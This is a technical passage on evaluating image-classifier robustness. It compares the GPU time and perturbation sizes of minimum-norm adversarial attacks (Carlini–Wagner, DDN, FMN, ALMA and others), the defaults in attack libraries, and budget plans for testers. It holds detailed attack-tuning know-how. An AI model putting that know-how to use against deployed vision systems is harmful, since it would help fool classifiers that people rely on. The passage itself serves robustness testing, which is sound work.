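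Times within a single paper can also be hard to compare. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tested attacks that move toward a corner of the permitted region instead of taking a step and projecting back. On a CIFAR-10 network, one step of such an attack took 1.3 milliseconds and one step of the fast gradient sign method took 154 milliseconds, although both need one gradient. A third attack took 251 milliseconds, but according to the paper it ran on single images and left the GPU partly idle. Evaluating the gradient can't account for gaps this large.

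The PGD times in the same table are more useful because they compare runs of the same algorithm. One step took 162 milliseconds and five took 665, about four times as long. These times suggest that each step takes 126 milliseconds and each run adds a fixed 37 milliseconds, so the time for a long run is almost proportional to its number of steps.

Testers need some published timing to plan their work. The time for one gradient evaluation on a named GPU at a stated batch size would be enough, and readers could replace it with their own measurement.

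### Newer cards and larger models

Recent papers rarely time a full Carlini–Wagner run, so current figures must come from other attacks. *AdvAD* (2025) reports that PGD took 25 seconds to attack ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with an RTX 3090. If PGD used 10 steps, a common choice, each gradient evaluation took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 6 on the GTX 1080 Ti. Some of that speedup comes from the smaller input, since images of 224 × 224 pixels have 56% as many values as Inception's.

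At 2.5 milliseconds, a full untargeted run with the same early stopping would take about 15 hours instead of 35.5, and the 100,000 targeted attacks would take 62 days instead of 148. The 2.5-millisecond estimate assumes 10 steps and would be half as large with 20. Either way, the targeted protocol would be faster on a newer card but still impractical on one machine.

Some newer attacks require just as much computation. ACA, the slowest method in the *AdvAD* comparison, took 82,239 seconds for the set, or 82 seconds per image. It ran on a card several years newer than the one on which the Carlini–Wagner attack took 128 seconds.

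The ratio of two attacks' running times may change less between GPUs than the times themselves. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), the unguided attack was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the earlier DiffAttack in three settings: ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on an L40, and ResNet-50 on an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. These attacks are very different from Carlini–Wagner, so this is only indirect evidence that ratios measured on older hardware still hold.

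Larger models offset some of the time saved by faster GPUs. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) found that attacks were consistently slower on ViT-B, a vision transformer, than on the smaller ResNet-18. The attacks in *VIP* took less than five minutes per run on average, but times varied widely between images because some allowed earlier stopping. At five minutes each, 1,000 runs would take about three and a half days.

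The type of classifier can matter even more than its size. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies models that describe each image by the parameters of a small network and then classify those parameters. It reports that, on an RTX 2080, classifying one MNIST digit took 1.5 seconds and 100 PGD steps took 150 seconds. At that rate, 90,000 Carlini–Wagner steps would take 37.5 hours for a single digit and target. Rony and colleagues needed less than a second per image on the same dataset.

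Researchers often reduce GPU time by running far fewer steps. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a single c of 5 and 200 steps, 450 times fewer than the 90,000 a full run allows. Its standard evaluation combined three datasets, three models and five attacks, and the main experiments took about 70 hours. If Carlini–Wagner accounted for a fifth of that time, or 14 hours, full runs would have taken 6,300 hours, or almost nine months of GPU time.

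## What is lost when Carlini–Wagner is cut short

A tester can save time on a Carlini–Wagner run by trying fewer values of c, taking fewer steps for each, starting from a better c, raising the learning rate, ending a loop when progress stalls, or stopping at the first success. Some of these changes barely worsen the results, but others make the perturbations several times larger even though the success rate stays high.

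### Fewer steps for each c

Cutting the attack from 10,000 steps to 1,000 is the safest way to save a lot of GPU time. In 92% of Carlini and Wagner's tests, Adam came within 5% of its optimum in 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues' 1,000-step loops gave distances in the same range as full runs.

Limiting each loop to 1,000 steps saves 90% of the steps if every loop would otherwise run its full 10,000, but early stopping often makes the saving smaller. The ImageNet loops that Rony and colleagues timed ended after about 2,370 steps on average, so the same limit would save 58% of their steps.

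The remaining 8% of cases matter most for the hardest target. If each of nine wrong labels independently has an 8% chance of getting a perturbation more than 5% too long, 53% of images have at least one such label. Carlini and Wagner observed the 8% rate while testing loss functions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it may not hold for ImageNet.

### Fewer values of c, and where to start

On MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). The search multiplies c by ten after each failure, so a search that starts at 0.01 and tries only four values stops at 10, and the attack fails on an image that needs 32. With a fifth value, the attack succeeds at 100, but that is about three times what the image needs, and the search ends before it can lower c.

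Fixing c at a single value removes the search over c and cuts computation by a factor of nine. This works well only if most images need a similar c, which was not true on MNIST.

A good starting value of c makes a short search much safer and requires no extra computation. It is better to start too low than too high, because the search can raise c tenfold after trying one value but must try more than three to lower it as much. A very low start still wastes time. Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded on MNIST with c below 0.1, so a search that starts at 0.001 usually spends its first two loops, or 20,000 steps, on values that fail. The starting value can determine whether the attack succeeds when the search tries only three or four values of c, although the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes it as unimportant when the search tries many.

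### A higher learning rate

According to a comment in Carlini's program, larger learning rates converge faster but give less accurate results. The amount of accuracy lost depends on the images.

On MNIST, a short run needs a high learning rate because most pixels are black and the tanh transformation makes black pixels slow to brighten. Raising a black pixel to 0.1 takes more than 600 steps at a rate of 0.01, just over 60 at 0.1 and about 12 at 0.5. A run of 25 steps at the usual rate of 0.01 would leave the black pixels almost unchanged.

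On photographs, by contrast, Adam's first step can be too large. At a learning rate of 0.01, it moves an entirely mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of 0.28, as much as the average final perturbation in a full run. A higher rate would make the first step larger, and a short run has little time to undo it.

### Stopping early

Carlini's rule ends a loop when the loss has stopped falling. In Rony and colleagues' full runs, it saved between 40% and 76% of the steps. The rule is more likely to stop a short loop too early, because ten checks in a loop of 100 steps are only ten steps apart, and the loss can easily rise for that long while the image is crossing the boundary.

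This may have happened in Rony and colleagues' short runs. Their untargeted attack on ImageNet was allowed 100 steps with a single c but used 48 on average. Running the other 52 would have added about 0.3 seconds per image. It is unclear whether the extra steps would have helped, but early stopping saves so little time in a run this short that it makes sense to turn it off.

Stopping at the first success saves much more time but also loses much more, because the attack ends before it has begun to shorten the perturbation. The first image with the target label shows only that the model can be fooled. A more careful version finishes the loop for the first c that works and skips the rest of the search. This loses nothing in the linear example, but on a real network c may be up to ten times too large, and the perturbation is likely to be longer than necessary.

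### Two ways to spend 100 steps

In 2018, Rony and colleagues limited the whole attack to 100 steps. One version tried four values of c with 25 steps each (4 × 25), and the other used all 100 steps on one value (1 × 100). The table gives success rates and mean L2 distances for targeted attacks.

| Dataset and target | 4 × 25 | 1 × 100 | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average | 96.1%, 2.83 | 86.9%, 2.09 | 100%, 1.95 |
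| MNIST, hardest | 69.9%, 5.01 | 31.7%, 2.61 | 100%, 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 99.8%, 0.32 | 99.3%, 0.31 | 100%, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 98.7%, 0.51 | 95.8%, 0.42 | 100%, 0.39 |
| ImageNet, average | 99.1%, 4.28 | 96.7%, 1.77 | 100%, 0.96 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 80.6%, 8.73 | 66.2%, 2.30 | 100%, 2.22 |

The full-run figures for ImageNet are Carlini and Wagner's, from a different sample of images.

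Cutting the attack short reduced success only slightly on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, success fell sharply for the hardest targets, because an image counts as a success in that case only if the attack reached every label it tried. On MNIST, a success rate of 96.1% per attack would give 70% over nine labels if failures were independent, and the measured rate was 69.9%.

On ImageNet, the same calculation for 100 labels predicts 42%, but the measured rate was 80.6%, so the failures must cluster on certain images. About 870 of the 100,000 attacks failed, and they involved only 194 of the 1,000 images. With the same settings, rerunning only the failed attacks would take less than 1% of the time needed to rerun them all.

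### Means that leave out the failures

On the hardest targets, the 1 × 100 run's mean distance is within 3% of the full run's on MNIST and within 4% on ImageNet. Distance alone makes the short run look better than it is, because these means cover only successful attacks, and on MNIST it succeeds on fewer than a third of the images.

Suppose four images have nearest adversarial examples at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A perfect attack finds all four, with a mean distance of 2.5. A short run that makes every perturbation 20% too long and fails on the last image finds examples at 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6. Its mean over those three successes is 2.4, which is smaller than the perfect attack's even though the short run did worse on every image.

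The ImageNet results show the same effect. For an average target, where 96.7% of attacks succeeded, the 1 × 100 perturbations were 85% longer than the full run's. For the hardest targets they were only 4% longer, probably because the images that would have raised the mean are among the 34% that failed.

In Rony and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet test, all three versions of the attack ran on the same images and succeeded on every one, so failures don't distort the comparison. The mean distance was 0.47 for the full run, 0.99 for 1 × 100 and 1.58 for 4 × 25. The short runs' perturbations were 2.1 and 3.4 times as long on average.

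When some attacks fail, a tester can either compare distances on just the images where both attacks succeeded or use Rony and colleagues' median, which includes the failures. In the untargeted MNIST test, DeepFool succeeded on 75.4% of images, with a mean distance of 1.97 over its successes and a median of 2.29 over all images. For the 1 × 100 run on the hardest MNIST targets, the median attack failed, so there is no median distance to report.

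### Why searching for c helped success and hurt distance

The 4 × 25 run succeeded more often because it could raise c. On MNIST both runs started with c at 1. The 1 × 100 run could not succeed on an image that needed a c of 32, while the 4 × 25 run could go on to try 10, 100 and 1,000.

Some of the 4 × 25 run's extra successes were on difficult images, which raises the mean, but this explains only a small part of the difference. If the 4 × 25 run had matched the 1 × 100 run's distances wherever the 1 × 100 run succeeded, its extra successes would have needed an average perturbation of 106, more than 100 times the full run's average, to raise the ImageNet mean to 4.28. The 4 × 25 run's perturbations must therefore also have been larger on images that both runs solved.

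The main reason is probably that each loop restarts from the original image and has only 25 steps, which leaves little time to shorten the perturbation after reaching the target label. The settings also differed. Rony and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.5 for 4 × 25 on MNIST and 0.1 for 1 × 100. On ImageNet, 4 × 25 started with c at 10 and could lower it only to 1.25, even after three successes in a row, while 1 × 100 used a c of 1 throughout. On CIFAR-10 both versions used the same learning rate and starting c, and their average distances differed by only 5%.

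These settings came from a separate search for each dataset over five learning rates and seven values of c. A tester who uses untuned settings would probably do worse. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the selected learning rate was 0.01, the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have worked better. With better tuning, stopping at 100 steps might therefore lose less on ImageNet than these results suggest.

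### What the libraries run by default

Many testers use a library's default settings, and the default run lengths differ by a factor of 1,800. Foolbox keeps the original program's settings. MindArmour, which belongs to MindSpore, and the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark share a default one-eighteenth as long. The default in ARES, a library from THU-ML, is shorter, and the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is shorter still. The PyTorch library that Kim (2020) describes in *Torchattacks* has the shortest default. The library's documentation, Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch, lists a fixed c and 50 steps.

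| Library | Values of c × steps | Learning rate | First c | Share of 90,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 9 × 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | all |
| MindArmour | 5 × 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1/18 |
| Perceptron | 5 × 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1/18 |
| ARES | 4 × 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1/113 |
| ART | 10 × 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/900 |
| Torchattacks | 1 × 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 1/1,800 |

The defaults in ART and Torchattacks fall within the range that Rony and colleagues tested, so they are fine for a quick demonstration but not for measuring a model's robustness. Each ART step includes a line search with up to five halvings and five doublings of the step length, so its steps are not quite comparable. If ART still doubles c after a failure, as version 1.0.0 did, the ten values of c it can try stop at 5.12. ART also attacks one image at a time by default, so a tester with a GPU should raise the batch size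 first.

ARES uses a learning rate of 0.2, which is 20 times the original's 0.01. With the usual change of variables, the first step would move an entirely mid-grey Inception image by an L2 distance of about 51, compared with 2.6 at the original rate. The attack then has 199 steps left in each loop to move back towards the starting image.

MindArmour's default attack is weaker than a full run of its 5,000 steps would be, because an option called "fast" ends it as soon as every image in the batch has succeeded once. An easy image's perturbation therefore keeps shrinking only while the attack is still working on a harder one, so the result depends on which images share a batch. Turning the option off does not fully restore the search, because the code never resets its record of successes between values of c. Once an image has succeeded, the search keeps lowering c even if later values fail.

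The MindArmour code also calculates a gradient for every label at each step, although the margin loss needs only two. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 5,000 steps would take about 5 million backward passes per batch. That is far more than a full run of the original program, which has 18 times as many steps.

According to Foolbox's documentation, early stopping ends the inner loop once the attack has found an adversarial example, which differs from Carlini's rule. A tester who needs accurate distances should check which rule the code uses, or turn early stopping off.

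### A plan for 12 GPU hours

Suppose a tester wants the average-target result for 1,000 ImageNet images, with one random wrong label each, and has 12 hours on a card as fast as a GTX 1080 Ti. At 6 milliseconds per gradient evaluation, this pays for 7.2 million evaluations, or 7,200 per image. One way to divide them is:

| Stage | Images | Values of c × steps | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
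| Pilot, long run | 50 | 9 × 1,000 | 450,000 | 45 min |
| Pilot, two short runs | the same 50 | 4 × 1,000, twice | 400,000 | 40 min |
| Main run | the other 950 | 4 × 1,000 | 3,800,000 | 6 h 20 min |
| Rerun of failures | about 10 | 9 × 10,000 | 900,000 | 1 h 30 min |
| Check on successes | 50 | 9 × 2,000 | 900,000 | 1 h 30 min |

This adds up to 10 hours and 45 minutes. The rest is for loading the model, saving results and running small batches that don't use the whole card.

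The long pilot run gives the actual time per step and the best c for each of the 50 images. A sensible starting value is one below the best c for about three-quarters of the images, since the search raises c faster than it lowers it. The two short runs then start from that value with different learning rates, such as 0.01 and 0.003. The tester compares their distances with the long run's, image by image, and uses the better rate for the main run. If both short runs are much worse than the long run, attacking fewer images with more steps is better.

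The allowance of ten failures is based on Rony and colleagues' 4 × 25 run, which failed in 0.9% of average-target attacks on ImageNet. A main run with 40 times as many steps should fail less often on a similar network. A defended network may be harder to attack. If the tester expects 50 failures instead of 10 after the pilot, the failed attacks can be rerun with 9 × 2,000 steps each in the same total time.

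Rerunning the failures corrects the success rate but doesn't shorten successful perturbations that are longer than necessary. The last stage checks for these by repeating 50 randomly chosen successes with more steps. If their perturbations shrink by 10% on average, the main run's mean perturbation length is probably at least 10% too high, and the tester should report that along with the mean.

The hardest-target result needs a different plan because it requires attacking many labels per image. Attacking 100 images with 100 labels each takes 1 hour and 40 minutes at 100 steps per attack. The tester can then run 9 × 1,000 steps on every attack that failed and on the three labels per image that needed the largest perturbations. The three labels per image take 4.5 hours, and the failed attacks would take between 1.3 and 4.9 hours at the failure rates Rony and colleagues measured. The short attacks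 may rank the labels wrongly and leave out the hardest one, so the mean could be too low.

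## Faster attacks that seek equally small perturbations

Most steps in a Carlini–Wagner run repeat the same optimisation with different values of c. Several later attacks drop this outer search and run only once, checking the label and making the perturbation smaller or larger after every step. A run of 100 steps can therefore adjust the size 100 times, while a full Carlini–Wagner run changes c only eight times in up to 90,000 steps.

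### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Rony and colleagues introduced Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) in the same 2018 paper that timed the full Carlini–Wagner attack. DDN keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats five operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a distance α against it from the current image.
3. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the image before this move had the target label, and by 1.05 if it did not.
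4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 and round it to a whole grey level.

The attack returns the closest image with the target label from any step. The gradient affects only the direction of the perturbation, and whether the radius shrinks or grows depends only on the label. The attack doesn't use a weighted sum of distance and loss, so it doesn't have to search for c.

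For example, take a network with two labels and two pixel values, and let a and b be the changes to the pixels. Suppose the target's logit exceeds the original label's by

a + 0.5b + b² − 1

On the original image the target trails by 1. The nearest point with the target label is 0.690 away, but the first gradient points to a part of the boundary that is 0.784 away. With a starting radius of 0.7, α = 1 and no rounding, the first five steps are:

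| Step | Radius | Changes (a, b) | Target's lead | Target label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.657, 0.329 | −0.07 | No |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.594, 0.492 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.482, 0.552 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.697 | 0.408, 0.565 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.662 | 0.363, 0.553 | −0.05 | No |

The attack changes the perturbation's direction as well as its radius. At step 3 it succeeds at a radius of 0.733, slightly smaller than the radius at which it failed in step 1, because the perturbation has turned towards b. Step 5 fails because no image within 0.662 has the target label. Step 6 raises the radius to 0.695 and succeeds again, less than 1% above the true minimum.

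From then on, successes and failures tend to alternate. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the best distance can improve by 0.25% at a time even though each step changes the radius by 5%.

Rony and colleagues chose a 5% change in radius per step to suit a run of 100 steps. If all 100 steps succeeded, the radius would shrink from 1 to about 0.006, roughly what it takes to change one pixel value by one grey level. A run of 25 steps could shrink it only to 0.28, which is larger than the average untargeted perturbation on CIFAR-10, so a very short run needs a smaller starting radius. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. They used the same settings on every dataset, but tuned their short Carlini–Wagner runs for each one.

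### What DDN saves

The untargeted test used 1,000 images per dataset and ran on one GTX 1080 Ti. The table gives mean L2 distances and total times. The success rate was 100% unless the table shows otherwise.

| Dataset | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | Full Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.456, 1.5 s | 1.424, 15 s | 1.396, 857 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150, 4.7 s | 0.148, 48 s | 0.154, 1,793 s |
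| ImageNet | 0.383 (99.6%), 594 s | 0.362, 5,934 s | 0.469, 127,756 s |

On ImageNet, DDN took under ten minutes, about 1/215 of the time the full Carlini–Wagner run took, and its perturbations were 18% shorter. It failed on four images, but with 300 steps it succeeded on every image, and the mean perturbation length was 0.375. DDN rounds pixel values at every step, so the model gives its images the same labels after the tester saves them as ordinary files.

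The targeted results, again as mean L2 distances, are closer on the small datasets:

| Dataset and target | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 300 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | Full Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average | 1.976 | 1.958 | 1.951 | 1.948 |
| MNIST, hardest | 2.601 | 2.550 | 2.535 | 2.537 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.287 | 0.280 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.417 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.391 |
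| ImageNet, average | 1.026 (99.98%) | 0.902 | 0.844 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 1.707 (99.5%) | 1.363 | 1.224 | 2.22 |

Carlini–Wagner still finds slightly smaller perturbations than DDN for average targets on MNIST and for both kinds of target on CIFAR-10. At 100 steps, DDN's average-target perturbations are 1.4% larger on MNIST and 4.5% larger on CIFAR-10. But at the measured speeds, 9,000 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 take about 42 seconds with 100 steps of DDN and 4.5 hours with full Carlini–Wagner.

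Carlini–Wagner's ImageNet figures are for a different sample of images, which could explain the 6% difference for average targets at 300 steps. It probably doesn't explain the 39% difference for the hardest targets. The untargeted comparison, which used the same images, shows a difference in the same direction.

With 300 steps per attack, the protocol's 100,000 targeted attacks on ImageNet would take about 49 hours on the same card, compared with an estimated 148 days for Carlini–Wagner. Attacking 1,000 images with one random target each would take half an hour.

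DDN is also fast enough to use in training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set takes four minutes on the small network, instead of 25 hours. Rony and colleagues trained a larger network this way for 30 passes, and it kept 67.6% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.5. An earlier network that Madry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks kept 56.1%, but that training puts it at a disadvantage in an L2 test.

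### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, kept the idea of adjusting the radius after every step but changed how the attack does it:

- The tester does not choose a starting radius. Until the first success, the attack estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the logit gap by the length of the gradient, and adds this to the current length of the perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the gap is 1 and the gradient has length 1.118, so the first radius is 0.894.
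- The percentage by which the radius changes falls during the run, from 5% or 30% to 0.01%. The radius therefore settles down instead of moving by 5% until the end.
- The loss is the margin loss without its floor, instead of cross-entropy.
- The attack shortens a perturbation that exceeds the radius but does not stretch one that falls short. This matters mostly in other norms, which the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) also supports.
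- The run can start from an image that already has the target label. A ten-step binary search first moves this image toward the original.

Pintor and colleagues compared targeted attacks with 1,000 queries each, where a query is one forward pass. The table shows median L2 distances with one group of settings for each network and attack. "None" means that more than half the attacks failed.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | DDN | FMN |
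|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.50 | 2.64 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks | None | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.13 |
| MNIST, trained on L2 attacks | 4.72 | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.24 |
| MNIST, verifiably robust training | None | 5.31 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

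FMN's median perturbation was at most 4% smaller than DDN's on five of the seven networks, 22% smaller on another and 23% larger on the last. The FMN paper claims only comparable performance in L2 and reports larger gains in other norms. Carlini–Wagner was at a disadvantage because it ran 250 steps for each value of c, so it could try only about four values in 1,000 queries.

On an RTX 2080 Ti, a targeted query took 23.6 milliseconds with DDN, 25.4 with FMN and 25.8 with Carlini–Wagner on the first CIFAR-10 network in the table. On the ordinary MNIST network, the times were 3.4, 4.5 and 4.2 milliseconds. Because of its extra arithmetic, FMN took 32% longer than DDN on the tiny MNIST network but only 8% longer on the larger CIFAR-10 network, and the percentage should be smaller still on an ImageNet network.

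These attacks are faster mainly because they need fewer steps. On the CIFAR-10 networks, FMN took 13 to 29 queries to come within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000 queries. By the same measure, DDN took 18 or 19 queries and Carlini–Wagner took 42 to 144. FMN and DDN needed many more queries on the MNIST network with verifiably robust training, at 188 and 670 respectively.

### Following the boundary

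*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced the Brendel–Bethge attack. It starts from an image that already has the target label, finds the decision boundary by binary search, and follows it toward the original image.

At each step, the attack uses the gradient to estimate the boundary's direction. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the best move along the boundary that keeps pixel values in range and stays within a trust region, the area in which it relies on the estimate. The size of this region is the only setting. Staying near the boundary avoids flat areas around the original image, where gradients can be useless.

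A targeted Brendel–Bethge attack needs only a starting image that the network gives the target label, but solving the extra optimization problem makes each query slower. In Pintor and colleagues' targeted tests, a query took 26 milliseconds on the ordinary MNIST network, nearly eight times as long as a DDN query, and 49 milliseconds on the first CIFAR-10 network, about twice as long.

The Brendel–Bethge paper reports that its attack was robust to poor settings, but later tests are less favourable. When Pintor and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the first CIFAR-10 network, Brendel–Bethge's median distance was 0.63 if they kept the best of several runs for each image, but 0.86 if they used one group of settings for all images. DDN's median rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) left Brendel–Bethge out of their comparison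 because the official program kept crashing.

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also stays near the boundary, but it does not need an adversarial starting image. It treats the network as linear around the current image to estimate the distance to the boundary, then steps slightly farther than that to change the label.

FAB is a poor fit for targeted testing because, as Pintor and colleagues explain, it cannot be made to produce a particular label. Its "targeted" version aims at several labels in turn to find a closer untargeted example, and any wrong label counts as a success. The ordinary version also needs a gradient for every label at every step. For 100 steps, this took 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes with ten labels, and would take 100,000 backward passes with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which is more than a full Carlini–Wagner run.

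### Changing c at every step

Rony, Granger and colleagues took another route. Their attack, ALMA, still minimises distance and loss together, but it updates the weight on the loss after every step instead of restarting with a new c. The method comes from augmented Lagrangian optimisation, a standard way of handling constraints. For a targeted attack, the loss is:

y = (highest non-target logit − Zₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

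This adapts Croce and Hein's logit ratio by comparing the target with its strongest rival instead of the original label, so a win by a third label no longer counts as success. The loss is negative only when the target has the highest logit. The attack minimises the distance plus a penalty P:

P = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0

P = μy / (1 − ρy) if y < 0

Here μ serves the same purpose as c, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. After each step, the attack computes the slope of P at the current y and moves μ part of the way toward that value.

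For example, suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and the target is behind, with y = 0.5. The slope is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125. In a 1,000-step run, μ moves a tenth of the way to the slope, reaching 1.11. If the target is ahead, with y = −0.5, the slope is 1/1.5² = 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94. The weight on the loss therefore rises while the attack is failing and falls once it succeeds.

Moving μ only part of the way prevents sudden jumps. On one MNIST image, the final distance was 1.71 with this smoothing and 2.13 without it. The attack also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial image and the loss has not fallen by 5% in ten steps.

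ALMA takes one forward and one backward pass per step, like DDN and FMN. It supports chosen targets, but the published distances are for untargeted attacks. These are geometric means of the median L2 distance over three networks per dataset, two of them adversarially trained:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 0.43 | 0.51 |
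| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN, 100 steps | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Every attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time. On ImageNet, 100-step ALMA found perturbations a third smaller than full Carlini–Wagner did, so an attack that matches Carlini–Wagner may still produce perturbations far larger than the minimum. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the median perturbation sizes were 0.21 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.17 for DDN with 1,000 steps, and 0.10 for ALMA.

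Two details of the older attacks might explain part of this. At the usual learning rate of 0.01, the first Carlini–Wagner step can move a mid-grey image of 224 × 224 pixels by 1.9, almost 20 times the final distance that ALMA found. DDN's rounding erases changes smaller than half a grey level, and a perturbation of 0.10 spread over an image of that size averages 0.07 levels per value. It is unclear whether rounding was on in the comparison.

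### Adversarially trained networks

The differences between attacks are largest on networks trained to resist them. Rony, Granger and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the whole MNIST test set. The table gives success rates and median L2 distances. Carlini–Wagner ran for 90,000 steps and the other attacks for 1,000.

| Attack | Ordinary | Trained on L∞ attacks | Verifiably robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
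| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8%, 1.35 | 99.97%, 2.28 | 2.6%, none |
| DDN | 100%, 1.37 | 100%, 1.91 | 99.3%, 0.97 |
| FAB | 100%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 1.74 | 99.98%, 3.34 |
| FMN | 96.6%, 1.39 | 99.8%, 1.99 | 89.1%, 1.34 |
| ALMA | 100%, 1.32 | 100%, 1.55 | 100%, 1.26 |

On the last network, full Carlini–Wagner failed on 97% of images, although DDN changed the label of half of them with a perturbation below 1. A tester who relied on Carlini–Wagner alone would have judged this network very robust.

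Pintor and colleagues suggest that such networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original image, which would explain much of the table. If the gradient is zero, multiplying the loss by a larger c doesn't help. FMN divides by the gradient's length to estimate its first radius, so a nearly flat region can make the estimate far too large. DDN scales any nonzero gradient to length 1, so it still takes a full step.

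A hundred steps can be too few on these networks. When the steps increased from 100 to 1,000 on the verifiably trained network, ALMA's median perturbation fell from 4.96 to 1.26 and FMN's success rate rose from 68% to 89%. The training method also matters, as all five attacks had median perturbations between 2.59 and 2.71 in their longer runs on another MNIST network, which was trained on L2 attacks.

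No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image. Rony et al. (2018) tested several attacks on the MNIST network of Madry et al. The mean perturbation size was 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.84 for DDN, though DDN failed on 0.4% of images. Keeping the smallest perturbation that Carlini–Wagner, DDN or DeepFool found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69.

### A 2026 design: combining short runs

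Scionis and colleagues built on this in 2026 by dividing a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. They also turned AutoPGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min, which estimates its first radius from the gradient, as FMN does. It shrinks the radius toward the smallest successful perturbation after a success and expands the radius after a failure. It changes the step length in proportion to the radius and otherwise works like AutoPGD.

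To choose a combination, they started with no attacks and repeatedly added the queries that brought the largest improvement per query, averaged over 17 defended networks. They then tested the result on 13 others. The smallest L2 combination allows 4,000 queries per image, or 2,000 gradient evaluations:

| Attack | Queries for the main run | Queries for random restarts |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | None |
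| Primal-dual gradient descent | 400 | 1,000 |
| APGD_min, logit-ratio loss | 400 | 700 |
| APGD_min, cross-entropy | 500 | None |

Primal-dual gradient descent, like ALMA, adjusts the weight on the loss while it changes the image. DDN and FMN were also available, but the L2 combinations did not include either. Their absence does not prove that they are weak on their own, because the selection favours attacks that find perturbations the others miss.

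AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes AutoPGD and FAB. On all 13 test networks, the combination left robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network at an L2 radius of 3, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 16.8% under the combination. A larger version with 12,000 queries lowered it to 15.5%. AutoAttack used only 2,204 queries per image on that network, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. On a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.5, however, the combination lowered accuracy to 70.5% with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack lowered it to 71.1% with 7,006.

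All of these results count any wrong label as a success, even for runs aimed at a particular label. A tester can aim the same attacks at a chosen label, but should check that the program counts only that label as a success. At 6 milliseconds per gradient evaluation, the 4,000-query combination would take 3.3 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images, and the 12,000-query version would take 10 hours.

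## Comparisons that give every attack the same budget

Published results for the same attack on the same dataset can differ considerably. For the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner on CIFAR-10 with average targets, Carlini and Wagner reported a mean perturbation of 0.33, Chen and colleagues 0.39, and Rony and colleagues 0.28. When Rony and colleagues ran this attack and DDN on the same network, DDN reached 0.293 in 100 steps, so its perturbations were 4.5% longer. Comparing DDN's 0.293 with Chen and colleagues' 0.39 would instead make DDN's perturbations appear 25% shorter.

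The networks, images and step counts differed between those papers. Some papers report the success rate at one preset radius, while others report the median distance, and neither can be calculated from the other. Cinà and colleagues add that library versions of an attack often differ from the original code, and that inventors tend to test a new attack in a setup they chose themselves, where it beats earlier attacks.

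### An earlier design

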